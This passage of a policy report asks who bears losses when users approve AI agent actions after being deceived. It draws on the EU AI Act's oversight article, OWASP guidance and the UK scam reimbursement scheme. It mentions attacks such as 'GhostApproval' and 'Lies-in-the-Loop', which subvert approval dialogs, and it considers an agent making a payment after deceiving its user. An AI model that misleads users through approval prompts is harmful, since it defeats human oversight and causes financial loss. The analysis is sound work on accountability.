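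### What the EU's oversight rule requires

A vendor's threat model determines how the vendor handles bug reports, but it can't settle who legally bears a loss. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight might seem to help. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including through suitable interfaces. Those people must be able to interpret and overrule the system's output, and to stop the system. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

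The rule covers AI in certain regulated products and in listed areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, and points out that a system doesn't count as high-risk just because its design encourages automation bias. A coding or inbox assistant probably isn't covered in ordinary use, but an agent that ranks job applicants probably is.

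Providers also don't have to comply yet. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed it. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

Even then, it may not require much. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers could treat the duty as requiring only a notice that automation bias exists. Such a notice might achieve very little, since most people overlooked the disclaimer in HAT-Lab. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the article should require measures that make the bias less likely, but this is their interpretation and not settled law. They also point out that the organisation using the system controls some causes of the bias, such as workload. That organisation has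 a separate duty to assign oversight to competent and trained people.

Proving a breach would be difficult, because it is rarely possible to tell from a single bad approval that automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the records, for example to see how quickly someone made each decision. But in a case like GhostApproval, even a careful person would have approved the edit, so the requirement for effective oversight through a suitable interface fits better than the part about automation bias. A provider that breaks these rules can face a large fine, but the article doesn't set out who should compensate the deceived person.

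### What OWASP's advice means

OWASP's guidance is voluntary. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*, it recommends human approval as a protection against prompt injection and "excessive agency", which roughly means giving an agent more power than it needs. OWASP also lists attacks on people's trust in agents among the main risks, so it doesn't treat approval as proof that an action is safe. A vendor that adds an approval dialog has followed one piece of advice about reducing risk, but that advice doesn't make the user responsible for the risk that remains.

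### When the bank pays although the customer approved

In the UK, a customer's approval of a bank transfer doesn't settle who bears the loss. In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal deceives a customer into sending money themselves, and the bank's dialog may have been completely accurate. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most of these victims.

The scheme covers individuals, small businesses and small charities that send money through Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant bank transfers. Firms must repay up to £85,000 per claim and can deduct up to £100. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* adds that the scheme doesn't cover card payments, international transfers or cryptocurrency, and that a firm can refuse to refund a customer who took part in the fraud or was particularly careless. The regulator planned a limit of £415,000 but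 lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that victims got back £316 million in the scheme's first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in scams that it covers. Of about 438,300 claims, 301,500 were in scope. Firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care. So a deceived customer can usually still get a refund under the scheme, though a firm can refuse one if the customer was careless.

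In an independent evaluation that the PSR also published, the consultants Frontier Economics estimated that the policy reduced losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. The firms that had the most fraud beforehand improved the most, which suggests that having to pay gave them a reason to prevent it. After counting the firms' extra costs, Frontier put the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million.

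UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, says the evaluation undercounts scams that victims discover late, such as romance and investment fraud. This could make the recent fall in losses look larger than it was. In February, before the evaluation came out, Payment Expert (2026) quoted a specialist at a financial crime company who called the scheme "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system". The evaluation is evidence against that view, though the size of the effect is still uncertain.

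The scheme would help few of the people in this report's examples. An employee who paid a fake vendor would be covered only if the company was small enough, and someone who lost passwords or cryptocurrency to an infostealer wouldn't be covered. It isn't obvious how the scheme would treat a payment that an agent made after deceiving its user.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Does it say who bears the loss? |
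|---|---|---|
| OWASP's advice on human approval | Voluntary guidance | No |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Adopted, but applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| A duty to reduce automation bias under Article 14 | Laux and Ruschemeier's interpretation | No |
| UK reimbursement scheme | In force | Yes, for the payments it covers |
| Changes to make UK refunds more consistent | Consultation planned for December 2026 | Not yet decided |

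The scope of the planned consultation could still change, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). Contracts and general liability law could also decide a dispute about an agent, and the outcome may differ between countries.

### What would each way of sharing the loss encourage?

If users bear every loss from actions they approved, vendors have less reason to improve their dialogs. Vendors may gain by asking for approval more often, since each approval moves some of the blame to the user. The extra requests would make approval fatigue worse. Users would have a strong reason to be careful, but care doesn't help when the dialog hides the danger.

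Holding users responsible would also be a wasteful way to prevent attacks like GhostApproval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 developers each spent a minute a day checking where their project's files actually lead. That would take almost 1,700 hours a day, and some developers would still miss the danger. The vendor could instead build the check into the software once.

If vendors bear every loss, they have good reason to fix misleading dialogs, but also to block anything doubtful or charge much more. Some agents are free software with no company behind them to cover losses. Users might also become careless, though the UK evidence is fairly reassuring, as Frontier found no sign of reckless behaviour. The PSR's own data on caution is weaker evidence because it measures how often firms reject claims for carelessness, and firms may not think small claims are worth disputing.

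Banks are also better able to pay than most agent vendors would be. The UK scheme repaid an average of about £1,050 per in-scope claim, and a bank can see how much money left the account. If an attacker steals a key to a company's servers, the loss could be thousands of times higher and very hard to estimate. A scheme for agents would probably need a cap, and might have to cover only payments at first.

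The best compromise may be to make the vendor responsible when the dialog hid or misstated an important fact that the software had or could easily have found. The user, or their employer, would bear the loss after approving an action that the dialog described properly. Both would then have a reason to prevent the mistakes they can control. Vendors might respond by cramming every fact into the dialog, so responsibility would also have to depend on whether an ordinary user would notice the important one. Experiments like the November test of four dialogs could help to determine that.

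This rule would leave out the platforms that carry the lures. The UK scheme has the same gap, since payment firms pay even when the scam began on someone else's website. The PSR wants technology and telecoms companies to do more, and plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use. Publishing the data may help, but a search engine that had to pay part of the loss from a fraudulent ad would have a stronger reason to check its advertisers. It might also turn away some honest advertisers, especially small companies that it knows little about.

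Any rule that depends on what the dialog showed would need a reliable record of it. Vendors would have to save the text the user saw, the action that ran, and the software version. Without such a record, a user and a vendor could argue about whether a warning appeared, much as Wiz and Anthropic did.
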